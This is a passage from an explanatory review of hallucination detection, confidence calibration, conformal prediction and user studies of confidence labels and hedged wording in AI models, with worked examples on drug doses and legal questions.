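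They also don't report the delay in seconds. If each search took one second and the searches ran one after another, SAFE would need almost two minutes per answer and EAVer about three seconds, plus the time the models take to read and write. A developer could shorten SAFE's delay by running searches in parallel, but would still pay for all 107 searches.

### Marking doubtful words as the model writes

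A checker has to wait until a claim is complete before it can look it up. A name, date or citation has a clear beginning and end, so a program can judge it as soon as it appears. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built such a detector in four steps:

1. A model writes long, detailed answers about topics such as science, famous people and court cases.
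2. Claude 4 Sonnet picks out the names, dates, citations and similar details, searches the web for each one, and labels it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information".
3. The researchers train a probe to predict these labels from the model's activations. It gives each token a score between 0 and 1, and a detail takes the score of its highest token, because in "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.
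4. When the model answers a new question, the probe runs alongside it and highlights every token that scores above a threshold.

On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, a simple linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. A version that also makes small trained changes to the model reached 0.90. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 10% of the supported details, this version caught 72% of the unsupported ones. It did almost as well (71%) on medical questions, which were not part of its training.

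The probe adds almost no computation or delay. Most of the work is in labeling thousands of long answers by web search beforehand. Short trivia answers are easier to label, but probes trained only on those had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long text.

A probe on one open model also worked on text from other models, with an AUROC typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on the open model's own text. An outside company without access to a commercial assistant's activations could therefore run the assistant's answers through an open model and flag them there, though this requires an extra pass.

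Errors in the labels limit what the probe can learn. To test the labeling, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude found 80.6% of them, but it also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details, even though evidence for facts in Wikipedia is easy to find. The researchers also counted details labeled "insufficient information" as hallucinated, so the probe partly learns to predict which details a search would fail to confirm, and its marks combine two of the meanings in the first table.

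Such probes can also miss errors in how real things relate to each other. For example, a reply might say that doctors give penicillamine to patients who can't tolerate trientine. Both drugs are real, but the reply reverses their roles.

Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for use in products. They also tried stopping an answer whenever a token scored above the threshold, but when this reduced errors meaningfully, it also lost about half of the correct answers. A flag avoids that loss by leaving the text in place, as HALT's "Uncertain" marks do, but the reader then has to deal with the false alarms.

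### Newer detectors

Several teams have extended the method. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network, which can pick up more complex patterns. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses one probe to locate names and other details, a second to judge them, and two more to grade attempts to correct or retract them. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) scores whole steps of a model's written reasoning.

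A separate detector can also read the text without access to activations. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained detectors with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to mark the wrong tokens in mathematical solutions. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of marked tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens that the detector marked. An F1 of 67% could mean that both shares are about two-thirds.

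The largest detector scored 64–69% on solutions with errors, and the smallest did almost as well at 61–65%. In correct solutions, the largest left 96–99% of the tokens unmarked. But if it marked 2% of a correct 500-token solution, the reader would see ten highlighted tokens.

Finding exactly which words are wrong is harder than judging a whole answer, and results on factual text are similar or lower. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives an F1 of 59% for HaluGate, another detector that needs no access to activations. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) reports an average of 69% for its best detector on a current open model, Gemma-4-26B. The variant that ranked tokens best did much worse with a fixed threshold, because the right threshold differed between question sets. Developers have to choose a product's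 threshold before they know what users will ask.

Flags based on uncertainty also overlap with abstention. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, retested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors on two small models. The seven detectors that rely on uncertainty gave their highest scores to questions on which the model would say it was unsure under at least one prompt. For those questions, flagging adds little beyond instructing the model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure.

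The same detectors missed half of the errors that the model repeated under every wording, including when the prompt allowed "I don't know" as an answer. These persistent errors made up only 4% of the wrong answers. Another 64% were errors that some rewording corrected, and the detectors missed 36% of those. Probes that read the model's internal states did best on the persistent errors, which is a reason to prefer them to methods that compare repeated answers.

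### How many flags are deserved?

Suppose an answer contains 40 claims, 4 of them false, and a checker catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. On average, it flags 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 false claims and 0.1 × 36 = 3.6 true ones. The reader sees about seven flags, fewer than half of them on false claims, and about one false claim goes unflagged.

If only 1 of the 40 claims is false, the checker flags an average of 0.8 false claims and 0.1 × 39 = 3.9 true ones. The reader sees about five flags, and only 17% of them mark false claims.

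The next table repeats the calculation with the rates from the tests above. The tests used different material, so comparing the rows doesn't show which method is better.

| Checker | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Flags deserved, 4 of 40 false | Flags deserved, 1 of 40 false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% | 10% | 47% | 17% |
| Stronger probe, Llama-3.3-70B | 72% | 10% | 45% | 16% |
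| Claude 4 Sonnet with web search | 81% | 16% | 36% | 12% |
| EAVer (false alarms estimated) | 58% | 13% | 33% | 10% |

In general, if b is the share of claims that are false, s the share of false claims that the checker catches and f the share of true claims that it flags, then

share of flags deserved = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f).

At least half of a checker's flags will be on false claims only if f, the share of true claims it flags, is no higher than bs/(1 − b), where b is the share of all claims that are false and s is the share of false claims it flags. If s is 80%, that limit is 8.9% when 4 of 40 claims are false and 2.1% when only one is. As assistants make fewer mistakes, checkers have to raise far fewer false alarms to keep their flags equally informative.

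Flags can still save a careful reader a lot of work. In the example with four errors, a reader who looks up only the seven flagged claims finds about three of the errors, while looking up seven claims at random would find fewer than one on average. About 2.4% of the unflagged claims are false, compared with 10% of all the claims. A developer can choose the threshold so that the error rate among unflagged claims stays below a set limit on average, but only for questions that resemble the test data.

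### Where the checkers go wrong

Splitting a sentence can change its meaning. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, John Smith supports government regulations during a podcast about electric vehicles. If the checker extracts only "John Smith supports government regulations", it may find that Smith opposes regulating AI or healthcare and flag a true sentence.

A claim that has lost its context can also pass on the wrong evidence. A checker might reduce a sentence calling Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies to "Miller has been described as an architect" and find support on a page about a John Miller who designs buildings. Similarly, if a claim about a child's dose of trientine loses the patient's age, the checker could pass it after comparing the dose with the adult one.

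Splitting claims more finely doesn't solve this, and it has no natural end point. "California has banned plastic bags" could be split further into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". *CREDENCE* (2026) cites evidence that very fine splitting can make fact-checking worse.

A checker can also find support for a falsehood that many sites repeat. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several chatbots repeated false claims circulating online, sometimes after it had published corrections. People can also plant such claims deliberately. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) describes a BBC investigation which found that misleading pages could influence the answers of Google's AI Overviews and other major chatbots. If an assistant takes a false claim from such a page and the checker's search returns the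 same page, the claim will look well supported.

True but obscure facts cause false alarms because the search finds too little about them. Probes have a similar weakness. Obeso and colleagues found that every probe did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones. They suggest that larger models state true facts that the smaller model behind a probe hasn't learned.

New subjects are both obscure and unfamiliar. *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination* (Churchill, 2026) describes how Workloft, a small firm, dismissed a real Anthropic announcement as a probable hallucination. The announcement was about a standard for connecting AI agents to laboratory equipment, and a detail about a quantum computer's laser seemed too odd to be true. Opening Anthropic's page was enough to correct the mistake.

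In a field with few published sources, a checker may flag almost everything. Suppose the search finds evidence for only half of the 36 true claims in the earlier example. The checker then flags at least 18 true claims along with about three false ones, so about one flag in seven marks a false claim.

### Which products show flags?

Google offered the best-known public version in its Gemini assistant. According to help text from 2024, users could click "Double-check response" under an answer, and Google would search for content related to the answer's statements. Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, a page in a design library, describes how Gemini displayed stages such as searching and evaluating before it colored the text. Only users who asked for a check had to wait for one.

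The colors combined meanings that a reader needs to separate. Green meant that the search had found content likely to be similar to the statement. Orange meant that the search had found either content likely to be different or nothing relevant. Text without a color either had too little information to check or wasn't meant as a factual statement. A doctor who saw an orange dose would have had to click on it to learn whether a source disagreed or the search had found nothing relevant. Google's description of the feature included no accuracy figures.

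By October 2026, the same help page, retitled *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, described only a button that lists sources and no longer mentioned the colors. It doesn't state whether Google has withdrawn the feature.

The AI search engine Perplexity takes a narrower approach, letting users select a passage in an answer and click "Check sources" to look for evidence on that passage alone. AI Design Patterns, a site that reviews the interfaces of AI products, notes that the option appears only after a user selects text, so skeptical readers may never find it. A doctor would also have to suspect the dose before checking it, whereas an automatic flag could reveal an unsuspected error.

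## When can a confidence score be trusted within one domain?

Unlike a flag, which only marks a statement to check, a confidence score shows how likely the statement is to be right. The score can be reliable for one class of questions even if the model's confidence is unreliable in general. To make it so, the developer grades the model's answers to questions of that class and adjusts the scores to match how often the answers were right. This often removes most of the calibration error, but it doesn't make the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The correction also stops working when users' questions no longer resemble the graded ones.

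### Correcting a score against graded answers

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to show confidence scores for drug doses. The work has five steps:

1. Define the domain clearly enough that someone could sort questions into it, such as "starting doses of approved medicines".
2. Collect questions of that kind, record the model's answer and raw score for each, and grade the answers against the prescribing information.
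3. Use some of the graded answers to fit a correction that turns raw scores into realistic ones.
4. Check the corrected scores on the other graded answers, which played no part in the fitting.
5. Decide what users see when a question falls outside the domain. The simplest choice is no score.

Each domain needs its own correction because models can be overconfident on one subject and underconfident on another, as Michael and colleagues found.

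Temperature scaling, the simplest correction, divides the logarithms of the model's option probabilities by one adjustable number, T, and converts the results back into probabilities. If the model gives one dose 99% and another 1%, setting T to 4 lowers the 99% to 76%. The developer picks the T that best fits the graded answers. Platt scaling does much the same for a single score by fitting an S-shaped curve.

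Isotonic regression fits a step function instead of a smooth curve. It replaces each raw score with the share of correct answers among graded answers with similar scores. It merges neighboring steps where needed so that a higher raw score never gets a lower corrected score. If 74% of the answers stated at 95% confidence were right, users see 74%.

A more flexible correction needs more graded answers. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on four small models to tell correct medical statements from wrong ones. The raw scores had an average calibration error of 0.34. When fitted on only about 100 statements, Platt scaling lowered the error to 0.14. Isotonic regression, which is more flexible, lowered it only to 0.23, probably because its step function fitted chance patterns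 in the sample.

Isotonic regression can greatly improve the calibration of stated confidence. For one model in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), it cut the calibration error from 0.32 to 0.04 on a set of factual questions. On another set it cut the error only from 0.29 to 0.16, and on a third, where the error was already 0.014, it increased it slightly.

No correction can add information that the raw score lacks. In *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026), Google's medical model MedGemma classified images of colorectal tissue and gave nearly the same high confidence every time. Isotonic regression turned every stated confidence from 95 to 100 into 41%, which reduced the calibration error to 0.011. But the Brier score was no better than if the model's average accuracy had been used as the confidence for every image,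 so a pathologist still wouldn't know which images to check.

### How many graded answers are enough?

Suppose the developer decides in advance to show a "high confidence" label on every dose that scores above a threshold. On fresh test questions, 400 answers pass the threshold and 12 of them are wrong, so the observed error rate is 3%.

The true rate could be higher, because the 400 answers are a sample. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 4.8%, the error rate at which a sample of 400 would contain 12 or fewer errors only 5% of the time. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the labeled answers are wrong. One more error would have raised the bound to 5.1%.

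Smaller samples support much weaker claims. With 3 errors in 100 answers, the observed error rate is 3%, but the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is 7.6%. Even with no errors, the developer needs 59 answers to bring that bound below 5%.

The calculation is valid only if the developer chose the threshold before seeing the results. Someone who tries 20 thresholds and reports the best will probably pick one that did well on this sample by luck. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by splitting the graded answers in half. It uses the first half to propose thresholds and the second half to test them, from strictest to loosest. It stops at the first threshold whose upper bound exceeds the target and uses the last one that passed.

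### What happens when the mix of questions changes

Suppose 320 of the 400 answers were about adults, with 4 errors, and 80 were about children, with 8 errors. The error rates are 1.25% for adults and 10% for children. The total is still 12 errors in 400, and the bound of 4.8% is correct for this mix.

A children's hospital then adopts the assistant, and 80% of the labeled answers now concern children. The expected error rate is 0.2 × 1.25% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.25%, above the 5% that the developer promised. The model, the threshold and the correction have not changed, and the assistant is as accurate on each group as before. At these group error rates, the expected overall rate exceeds 5% once children make up more than about 43% of the labeled answers.

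The guarantee assumes that the test questions and future questions are exchangeable, meaning that only chance decides which ones the developer graded. Even when this is true, the guarantee applies to questions on average, not to each group of questions. A doctor's question about trientine for a nine-year-old falls in the group with a 10% error rate, and because that group has only 80 graded answers, the upper bound on its error rate is about 17%. If the developer had reported the two groups separately, the doctor would have known not to rely on the label.

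### Conformal prediction

Conformal methods use graded answers to determine how specific an assistant's response should be. For a multiple-choice question, conformal prediction returns a set of options instead of a single answer, and the developer chooses how often the set should contain the correct option.

With 99 graded questions and a target of 90%, the developer takes the probability the model gave the right option on each question and sorts these from highest to lowest. If the 90th is 15%, the system shows every option with a probability of at least 15%. A doctor might then see two possible doses instead of one. If future questions resemble the graded ones, at least 90% of the sets of options shown will contain the right one on average. This holds even for a poor model, although its sets will have to be large.

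In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) measured how large a set of answer options had to be to reach the 90% target. The test used 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic exam questions and two seven-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and the Arabic-focused Jais. The last column of the table gives the average set size as a share of all the options.

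| Model and language | Accuracy | Calibration error | After temperature scaling | AUROC | Options in a 90% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56% | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 63% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43% | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 78% |
| Jais, English | 37% | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 86% |
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 89% |

The sets met their targets almost exactly in all 24 settings that Mariya tried. But sets can meet their targets without being useful, since a random selection of 90% of the options would also contain the right one 90% of the time. The sets from Jais in Arabic were practically useless because two-thirds of them contained every option.

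Scaling also greatly reduced Jais's calibration error in Arabic, but only because it shrank nearly all the scores to around 30%, close to the model's overall accuracy. Qwen's scores in English were more useful. When Qwen answered only the 20% of questions where one option had the clearest lead, its error rate fell from 44% to 10%.

### Removing claims until an answer is safe enough

A long answer has no list of options, so Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted the method to remove claims. The developer chooses how often an answer should be free of false claims, for example 80% of the time, and then proceeds as follows:

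1. A language model splits each test answer into single claims, and another step scores each claim. The best scoring method was to generate five more answers and count how many contained the claim.
2. People grade the claims.
3. For each answer, the developer finds the lowest cut-off at which every remaining claim is true.
4. With 49 test answers and an 80% target, the developer sorts the 49 cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes the 40th.
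5. When a user asks a new question, the system removes every claim that scores below that cut-off and joins the rest into a shorter answer.

The 80% refers to whole answers, so one false claim among twenty counts as a failure. Mohri and Hashimoto graded 50 of GPT-4's answers on each of three subjects. For biographies, removing about half the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised that share by about 15 points. For mathematical solutions, removing only about a tenth raised it by a similar amount.

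With so few graded answers, the result also depends on which ones the developer grades. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly fitted the cut-off on a random half of each set, the share of answers without a false claim had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

Deleting claims one by one can also break an argument. If the system removes an early step from a calculation, the later steps no longer follow. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) proposes a version of the method that keeps the remaining claims coherent.

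At strict targets, the method can delete every claim in an answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, point out that an empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. They recommend also reporting how many answers still contain at least one claim, and how many contain enough correct information to answer the question. For some structured outputs, such as lists of names extracted from a text, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that any method of this kind must abstain at least a certain amount to meet the target.

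### Evidence from medicine, law and code

In medicine, larger models start out better calibrated. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested older models on 2,487 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.10 (lower is better), compared with 0.42 for the smaller Phi-3-Mini. Token probability did better than stated confidence for every model, though the difference for GPT-4o was only 0.01.

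Discrimination, or how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, is a harder problem. *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (2025) compared 48 models, and none had an AUROC above 0.63 for its stated confidence. On children's wrist X-rays, three models from 2024 were no better than chance, according to *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. Current models may well do better, but a developer would have to test them on the same kind of image to find out.

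Medicine is also too broad to count as one domain. Mishra and colleagues trained probes whose AUROC ranged from 0.71 in rheumatology to 0.86 in nephrology. They suggest that kidney disease has a more distinctive vocabulary, while rheumatic diseases share symptoms with many others. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared 10 models across 11 specialties and found that calibration varied with specialty and question type.

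Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested how models answer multiple-choice legal questions when the right answer is missing. Each of 5,314 questions quoted a US court opinion and asked which of five holdings (the points of law that courts decide) the opinion was citing. In a second version, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one in 1,670 questions and added the option "none of these". Accuracy fell by 10 to 19 percentage points across all ten models, and when the right holding was missing, they still picked a wrong one 30–86% of the time. In real research the right authority is often not among the candidates, so a developer who had tested only the first version would have overstated the models' reliability to lawyers.

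Four of the ten were decision models, a type introduced in September 2026 that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Their probabilities for "none of these" detected whether the right holding was missing with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.89. The most cautious of them, Jev, had a calibration error of 0.056. Demir also trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, on 10,000 labeled questions of this kind, which cut its calibration error from 0.50 to 0.02 and raised its AUROC from 0.66 to 0.89. Training on a domain can therefore improve discrimination, which recalibration can't, but here it took thousands of labeled questions instead of a few hundred.

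A lawyer could also use agreement between two models as a rough confidence signal. On the second version of the test, Gemini 3.8 Flash cited a wrong holding in 18.4% of cases. That fell to 9.4% when the system accepted its answer only if a decision model agreed. However, the share of questions the system sent to a person even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026), who works for the legal AI company JudicialMind, gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the facts of 200 European Court of Human Rights cases. For each case, the models estimated the chance that the court had found a violation. Their AUROCs were 0.83 and 0.85, about the same as that of a simple statistical model that counts words, and their calibration errors were 0.16 and 0.21.

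The 200 cases also had a different mix of outcomes from the court's data as a whole: half were violations, compared with 90% overall. When Saka combined the models' evidence with a formula that assumed the 90% rate, the calibration error rose to about 0.46.

Saka's final system decides only the cases where its confidence is highest and sends the rest to a lawyer. On 1,000 cases, 96.8% of its own decisions were right, and its unreviewed errors made up 0.5% of all cases. These figures imply that it decided only about one case in six. Always predicting a violation would have been right in 90% of all cases, so the gain in accuracy is smaller than it looks.

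For code, a developer can grade many answers with little effort by running tests on them, but programming tasks vary a lot. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) argues that a single Platt curve is wrong for a whole task because calibration error varies within it. It fits a separate curve for each cluster of similar examples, so each cluster needs enough graded answers of its own. If a developer divides 400 answers evenly among ten clusters, the upper bound on a cluster's error rate is 7% even when none of its 40 answers is wrong.

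### Forecasting, where events grade the score

In forecasting, the answer is a probability, and developers can eventually score it against what happened without expert graders. If the event happens after the forecast, the model can't have memorized the outcome. This makes forecasting a good test of whether models can give useful probabilities in a domain where they are constantly checked.

Results from 2026 suggest that AI systems' confidence scores can be trusted in forecasting. On the website Metaculus, people and AI systems forecast the same questions and receive scores for their probabilities. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question between May and August, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but it had been 20 points a year before that.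 Agence France-Presse (2026) reports in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that in September AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before.

These scores depend on knowledge of the subject as well as calibration, so a tie with professionals doesn't prove that a bot's 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time. The best bots may also search for news and combine many forecasts, so their results don't show that a chatbot's stated confidence is reliable.

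The skill may also not carry over to related tasks. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra greatly overestimated its chances of settling open mathematical conjectures. A developer who had corrected the model's confidence scores on news events would have had no basis for showing its scores on conjectures.

Forecasting has two practical limits as a source of graded answers. A question about next year takes a year to grade, and by then the developer has probably replaced the model. Many questions also depend on the same event, such as an election, so 400 forecasts may contain much less information than 400 independent ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) deals with a similar problem, in which a model makes several forecasts on one question. It treats all forecasts on a question as a single unit when estimating statistical error.

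### Is this question inside the domain?

An exam or a forecasting site supplies only one kind of question, but users can ask a general assistant anything. The assistant therefore needs a way to check that a question belongs to the tested domain before it shows a score. A hospital could provide a separate form that accepts only a drug, an age and a diagnosis. In an open chat, the developer needs a classifier, and if it wrongly accepts a question from outside the domain, the score may be unreliable.

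A classifier that makes few mistakes can still let through many questions from outside the domain, because most questions are outside it. Suppose 500 of every 10,000 questions are about drug doses, and the classifier recognizes 90% of these but wrongly lets through 2% of the others. The assistant then shows a score on 450 questions about doses and 190 about something else, so about 30% of the scores are untested. Suppose also that all 640 answers score high. If 3% of the high-confidence answers are wrong inside the domain and 20% are wrong outside it, the overall error rate is about 8%.

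Mistakes in the other direction do less harm. The other 50 questions about doses get no score, which leaves the user no worse off than with an assistant that never shows one. The developer should therefore set the classifier to reject borderline questions.

Classifiers often admit a question if it is similar to the tested ones, but similar questions can have very different error rates. Mishra and colleagues trained their probes on questions from the US medical licensing exam and tested them on Indian medical entrance exams. Both sets consist of multiple-choice medical questions in English, but the average AUROC fell by 0.21, to between 0.52 and 0.60 depending on the model. Rewriting the Indian questions in the American style made no difference. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect that the cause is how the exam writers made up the wrong options. A classifier that looks only at the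 subject would miss this difference.

The probes did better on 84 questions that patients had posted online, although these looked less like the exam questions used for training. The AUROC was 0.68 and 0.70 on the two larger models. Filtering questions by their distance from the training data would therefore have rejected some on which the score was still useful and admitted others on which it was nearly worthless.

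Saeed and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, leaving distance out of their confidence score and using it only to choose between thresholds. A question close to a tested domain gets that domain's threshold, and an unfamiliar one gets a stricter threshold. They tested small models with a target error rate of 10% on tasks that differed from the calibration data, such as sorting customers' banking requests. Choosing thresholds by distance made little difference.

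Combining several uncertainty signals into one score helped more. The version that did this exceeded the target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, compared with 5 to 15 for the version that used only the highest option probability. A rule that answered only when a conformal set contained a single option exceeded the target in 9 to 14.

Other researchers try to repair the guarantee. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to graded questions that resemble the new one, and its sets contained the right answer more often than standard conformal sets when the subject changed. However, if similar questions have different error rates, as with the two medical exams, this weighting won't help much. The method in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) has a proven guarantee only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate for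 every relevant group of questions, so the developer needs a second calibrated model to trust the first.

A more direct remedy is to test the classifier and the score together. The developer takes a random sample of real questions that the classifier let through, including any it should have blocked, and grades the assistant's answers to them. In the example above, the sample would show the 8% error rate, and the developer could raise the threshold or make the classifier stricter before promising anything.

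The sample goes out of date as users change, so the developer also has to watch for changes in the mix of questions. Saeed and colleagues compared how often the model chose each option in its latest 50 decisions with how often it normally did. This check caught 95–99% of changes in how often each option was correct, while detectors based on confidence or distance missed them. A drug assistant could track the share of questions about children and stop showing scores when it rises.

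### When the model is updated

A new model can give different raw scores to the same questions, so an old correction may no longer fit. On the English exam questions in Mariya's study, the best T was 8.7 for Qwen and 3.4 for Jais. A developer who replaced one with the other and kept the old T would show badly wrong scores. A version update may have a smaller effect, but the developer can't know without testing.

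Chen and colleagues show how such a mismatch affects conformal factuality. They filtered the claims in answers from the small model Qwen3-4B, using a cut-off fitted either to its own answers or to 50 annotated examples from GPT-4. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of answers without a false claim could fall below the target, especially when the target was strict and most of all in mathematics. Some ways of scoring claims stayed closer to the target, but not with every model, and they removed many more true claims.

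Changes around the model can have the same effect. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) considers a developer who calibrates a model that answers alone, then places it in a system where it reads other AI agents' answers first. The questions are the same, but the model tends to go along with the other agents, and the guarantee fails. A developer who adds web search or rewrites the assistant's instructions should likewise assume that the old test no longer applies.

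The safe procedure is to withdraw the score at each update and restore it only after a new test. If the domain has fixed questions with known answers, a program can grade the new responses in minutes. For free-text answers about drug doses, a pharmacist may have to read 400 responses for every release. A company that updates its model every month can probably afford such expert grading in only a few domains.

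## What do users do with these signals?

A reliable signal helps only if users notice it and interpret it correctly. In experiments, confidence labels change people's opinions of an answer only slightly, and few people open the sources an assistant cites. Hedged wording has the best evidence of helping users. In one experiment, people's accuracy on medical questions was about nine percentage points higher when the assistant sometimes began with "I'm not sure, but" than when it never did.

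### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Trust is how much people say they trust an assistant, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. Reliance is how they use its answers, for example whether they give the same answer themselves. Final accuracy is the share of questions they get right with the assistant's help.

Researchers separately measure overreliance, which is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance, which is rejecting a right one. A signal succeeds if it reduces overreliance without adding much underreliance.

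Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 questions right and users accept 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong. They act on 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. A banner warning that AI makes mistakes then lowers acceptance to 70% for right and wrong answers alike, so users act on 56 right answers and 14 wrong ones. They trust the assistant less and avoid four errors, but they also lose 16 right answers. With a better signal, users might still accept 90% of right answers but only 50% of wrong ones. They would then avoid eight errors and lose no right answers, although overall acceptance would fall only to 82%.

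Final accuracy also depends on what people do after they reject an answer. A doctor who doubts a dose of trientine can check the prescribing information, but someone with no other source can only guess.

### What people take "confidence" to mean

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied confidence labels and source links. Between March and June 2025, they interviewed eight people, then surveyed 1,000, then ran an experiment with 5,151. All the participants were Americans who already used AI.

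The interviewees, aged 16 to 29, all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a figure such as 85% meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, so there was no need to check again. Several people switched between meanings during the same interview.

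These readings lead to different decisions. If a doctor sees 74% beside a dose and thinks it means that 74% of the reply is accurate, the doctor may assume the dose is in the accurate part. Warren and colleagues recommend explaining what a score means and where it comes from. A developer who has tested the score in one domain could do this in a few words, such as "right on 74 of 100 similar questions".

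About 95% of the 1,000 people in the survey said they verified AI answers at least some of the time, but only 14 said they always did. People mostly checked by searching online or looking at the sources the chatbot gave. They were least likely to ask the chatbot how confident it was or to compare several chatbots. Still, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, compared with 42% for role-playing and games.

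### How much do indicators change opinions?

In the experiment, each person studied one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. It showed either a right or a wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

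Some people saw no indicator. Others saw a confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with hedged or confident wording. The researchers assigned high and low confidence at random, so right and wrong answers were equally likely to have a high-confidence label.

On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. They rated right answers higher than wrong ones by about the same amount, so they could barely tell them apart unaided. The effect of high confidence on ratings didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers. If the two effects add up, labeling every right answer high-confidence and every wrong one low-confidence would have roughly doubled the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers, to 0.3 points.

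The format mattered little. Text labels and source icons produced slightly more initial trust than percentages, the format most interviewees had said they preferred. No indicator produced significantly more or less trust than showing no indicator.

The researchers then told people whether the answer was right. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points after right answers and fell by 1.42 after wrong ones, and the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect. This is weaker evidence against indicators than it may seem, because someone who knows that an answer is wrong no longer needs a label estimating whether it is. In ordinary use, people have to decide whether to trust an answer before they find out if it is right, and many never find out.

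Confident mistakes reduced trust more than hesitant ones, partly because people shown high confidence had started out more trusting. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that developers err on the side of low confidence. But constant low confidence would lead people to doubt correct answers, an effect the experiment didn't measure.

People were more skeptical of the medical answers regardless of the indicator. Warren and colleagues say that confidence indicators also seemed to work less well in medicine, but they found no significant difference between topics in how the indicators affected perceived accuracy. The larger limitation is that people only rated a screenshot, with no decision to make and no link to click.

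### Hedged wording

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) measured users' decisions. In the study, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. For two groups, half of the AI answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or impersonally ("It's unclear, but it seems").

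Because half of the AI's answers were right and every question had only two possible answers, the published averages also allow a rough estimate of reliance on each kind:

reliance on right answers = agreement + accuracy − 50%

reliance on wrong answers = agreement − accuracy + 50%

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Final accuracy | Agreed when it was right (estimate) | Agreed when it was wrong (estimate) |
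|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers, never hedged | 80.9% | 63.9% | 95% | 67% |
| Half hedged, first person | 74.8% | 72.8% | 98% | 52% |
| Half hedged, impersonal | 77.6% | 67.9% | 96% | 60% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | 83% | 34% |

The last row shows how often people who never saw the AI's answers gave the same answers. First-person hedges reduced overreliance without increasing underreliance. They also lowered people's willingness to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect on accuracy, which could be due to chance.

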